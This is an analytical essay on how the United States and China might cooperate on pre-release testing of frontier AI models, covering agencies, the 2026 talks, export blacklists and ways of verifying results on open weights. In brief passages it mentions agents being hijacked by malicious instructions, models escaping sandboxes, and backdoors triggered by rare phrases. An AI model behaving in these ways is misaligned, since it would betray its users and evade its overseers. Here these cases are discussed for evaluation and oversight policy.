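| Access to the leadership | Party commissions, vice-premiers | Treasury secretary, White House offices |

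Suppose Xi and Trump agreed that each country would warn the other about any model that could disable a power grid. Somebody would have to obtain the model, and an evaluator would have to define the danger and test for it. The security services would decide what they could reveal, economic officials would consider the harm to the company, and diplomats would deliver the warning. If any of them refused to take part, the warning might never be sent. The Asia Society concludes that endorsement by leaders alone "produces a channel rather than a process".

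The American agencies have similar problems. CAISI has the government's largest group of frontier-model testers but no power over releases. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the executive order of June 2026 and wants to lead, but its main work is defending networks. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has Trump's confidence and leads the negotiations with Beijing, but his staff is small and his department has never had a major role in AI.

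CAISI has examined unreleased models with their developers' consent, but no American agency has a general power to hold up a release. China's CAC can hold up a public chatbot but has no known programme for testing unreleased models for extreme risks. The Asia Society finds that Chinese testers have not worked as closely with developers as CAISI has, and that they appear to lack comparable links with experts on biology and cyberattacks for classified tests.

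Sheehan also says that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while those in power often don't have the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. Xue Lan at Tsinghua and the staff of Concordia AI know the foreign safety community well, but they cannot make commitments for a ministry. The CAC dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s and still hosts an international internet conference, but as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

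He therefore suggests dividing the work. The NDRC could lead the delegation, because it coordinates AI policy and has close ties to its former head, He Lifeng. The CAC could lead a working group on testing, with help from TC260 and CNCERT. This would include both the regulator and people who understand its standards in the talks. But the CAC would have to accept a delegation led by an agency of its own rank, and the commerce and foreign ministries would have to give up some of their role in the talks.

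Senior politicians' responsibilities are divided along the same lines. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang science and planning, and Zhang Guoqing MIIT, while He Lifeng handles trade with the United States. The Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and thinks Xi has balanced these portfolios deliberately. That supports the theory that leaders divide power on purpose, although an outsider's reading of who holds which post is weak evidence of Xi's motives. If the four men disagreed about what to tell the Americans, they might need Xi to decide.

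The Asia Society sees bureaucracy as only part of the problem and regards mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental. It uses the gap to explain why talks may fail even when leaders want them to succeed.

### The dialogue in 2026

American interest in AI risk revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic briefed officials on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society wrote about the agreement in June.

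During the visit, Bessent said on television that the United States wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This gave both governments a common enemy and avoided the question of how they might use AI against each other. But he also talked of putting American values into AI models and spreading them around the world. Fudan University's account treats this as an attempt to set global norms, and a Chinese agency would find it hard to adopt a shared test that Washington promoted that way.

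By September the talks had moved to economic officials. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng is senior enough to bring several ministries together. But the commerce ministry has had no role in testing models, and it may be tempted to trade promises about AI for lower tariffs or better access to chips.

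Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the technology AI, while the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups.

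*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. MiniMax's discovery in December that its M4 model could break some modern encryption shows why the definition matters. The discovery might not count as an incident because nobody had been attacked, but foreign governments that use the same encryption would want to know about it. It is also unclear whether MiniMax should tell MIIT, the CAC or the MSS, and which of them would pass the warning on. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

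Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, as covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

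The main result Bessent announced afterwards concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that both leaders wanted people involved in any major military action. This extends an understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement contains nothing for evaluators to test. It is unclear whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

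The missing details fit the Asia Society's prediction of a channel without a process. They also fit Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails, which he expressed at the September summit. If the two governments' leaders want to exchange methods but still can't agree on which technical bodies will take part, the bureaucratic explanation will look stronger.

The two governments might begin with biological and nuclear weapons, since neither wants other countries or terrorists to gain them. The Asia Society says this may be the easiest subject for technical exchange. It considers cyberattacks more sensitive because of American complaints that China hacks infrastructure, distills American models and steals intellectual property. Sheehan is less sure that Beijing shares the concern about the spread of weapons. He suggested on ChinaTalk that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than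 the United States does. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both disagreed. Gewirtz said China is less interested because it doubts how much AI adds to existing dangers. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing test result could reduce those doubts.

### Blacklists, spying and rival tests

Some obstacles would remain even if China named a single evaluator. One is that the United States has blacklisted BAAI, which has long worked with Western scientists. The Commerce Department announced the listing in March 2025, two months after Biden left office, although the Asia Society attributes it to his administration. The confusion may come from the Biden administration's listing of another Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), that January.

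Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to organisations on the blacklist, known as the Entity List. The list does not forbid conversation, and published research is generally exempt. An American institute could therefore discuss a public benchmark with BAAI, but it would need legal advice before sending unpublished test software, and many officials would choose another partner instead.

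Both governments also fear that testing could serve as cover for spying. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. The Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for sensitive American technology. The suspicion has a technical basis, because an evaluator sends a model thousands of prompts and records the answers, and a company can use the same material to train a rival model. This technique is called distillation. Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

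The MSS's role makes the problem worse. An official from one of its evaluation centres is a vice-chair of WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety. A foreign laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might hesitate to describe it to the group, for the same reasons that foreign companies are wary of China's vulnerability databases.

Chinese officials have similar fears about American testing. Under rules from January 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips must pass through the United States for testing before they go to Chinese buyers. According to Fudan University, this requirement heightened Chinese concerns about tampering or backdoors. Beijing also sees close cooperation between American developers and security agencies as a sign that the developers are becoming part of the national-security state. A classified American test would do little to change that view, because China could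 not check it.

Foreign tests of Chinese models have also become part of the rivalry. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. This was a useful warning for anyone building an agent. But CAISI also compared the models' cost and their repetition of Chinese government narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates", so a Chinese reader could reasonably see the whole evaluation as advertising.

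Political interference has since made CAISI's position harder. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, according to press reports cited by the Asia Society, officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government put the new executive order into effect. If the government decides which results appear, foreigners cannot know what it has held back. Chinese institutes have the same problem, and theirs is probably worse.

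CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July 2026 is easier to trust, because two governments took part and because the finding that the model did poorly against the best closed models does not exaggerate the Chinese threat. A sceptic could still say that the finding makes American companies look good. The test would have been more convincing in Beijing with a partner from a country less closely allied with Washington.

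### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China could seek recognition through a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi personally promoted it at a Pacific summit in November 2025, and China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The Asia Society describes it as part of an effort to route AI governance through the United Nations and institutions led by China. Trump had already agreed to AI talks in May, two months before the signing, although Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say China's partnerships with those 28 countries pushed Washington into them.

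The organisation might help its members agree on common tests. Many of them use Chinese models and have few evaluators of their own, and a government without a testing laboratory may prefer a Chinese result to none. Persuading non-members would be harder, because the organisation is based in Shanghai and owes its existence largely to Chinese diplomacy. The agencies that reviewed China's nuclear and vaccine regulators had standards and experts independent of Beijing. To play a similar role, the organisation would need foreign inspectors who could publish a critical report about a Chinese institute.

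The United States is unlikely to join. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection applies to any international authority over AI, so a better-designed Chinese proposal would probably not satisfy him.

### Cooperation that has worked

Scientists have made more progress than governments. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua signed statements on AI "red lines" with Western colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings in England, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The Beijing statement opposed, among other things, systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. The statements may have influenced the red lines in the Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework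 and DeepSeek's policy, though they were one of several sources for the idea.

Chinese companies have also joined foreign initiatives. Zhipu, for example, signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These contacts have produced shared vocabulary and personal trust but, as far as the public record shows, no joint test of a frontier model by a Chinese state institute and a foreign government. Neither side has tried very hard. The Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers even when both attended the same conferences.

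Sheehan sees a practical reason for Americans to start. Chinese models reach users everywhere, so better tests in China would protect Americans too. He said in May that Chinese developers are far behind American companies in testing their own models for frontier risks, partly because government requirements on content already take so much of their effort. The two sides could begin by separately running the same tasks on an old open-weight model and then explaining any differences, so neither would need to test the other's secret models.

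### Checking results on open models

Open weights let foreigners check a Chinese test result without trusting the people who produced it. A foreign laboratory can download the same model, repeat a random sample of the tests and compare the answers. If a Chinese evaluator publishes results for 500 tasks and has falsified 25, a laboratory that repeats 60 tasks chosen at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one false result. Models don't always behave the same way twice, so the laboratory would have to run each task several times before accusing anyone of fraud.

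It would also need to know that both teams tested the same model. The Chinese evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing a single number in the file would almost certainly produce a different code. Once the developer released the weights, anyone could recalculate the code and check whether it matched.

Checking the results still takes money and skill. Just storing the 2.74 trillion parameters of MiniMax's M4, at one byte each, would take more memory than two servers provide, even with eight H200 chips in each. A government could rent the computers, but it would also need people who know how to bring out a model's full abilities. Without them, it might repeat a weak test and wrongly confirm that a model is safe. It also might not have the questions for weapons-related tests, because the original testers would have good reason to keep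 them secret.

The weights also don't show whether a model escaped its sandbox during training, what a developer does with stronger models inside the company, or which safeguards protect the online version. A developer could even have trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase that ordinary tests would be unlikely to include.

Above all, foreigners can check the weights only after the developer has published them, when nobody can recall them. A Chinese institute could partly overcome this by building a record of accurate reports. Before each release, it could deposit its sealed results and the model's hash with a foreign institute. Once the weights were public, others could compare those results with their own tests. After several accurate reports, a foreign government would have some reason to believe the institute's next warning about a model it could not yet examine.
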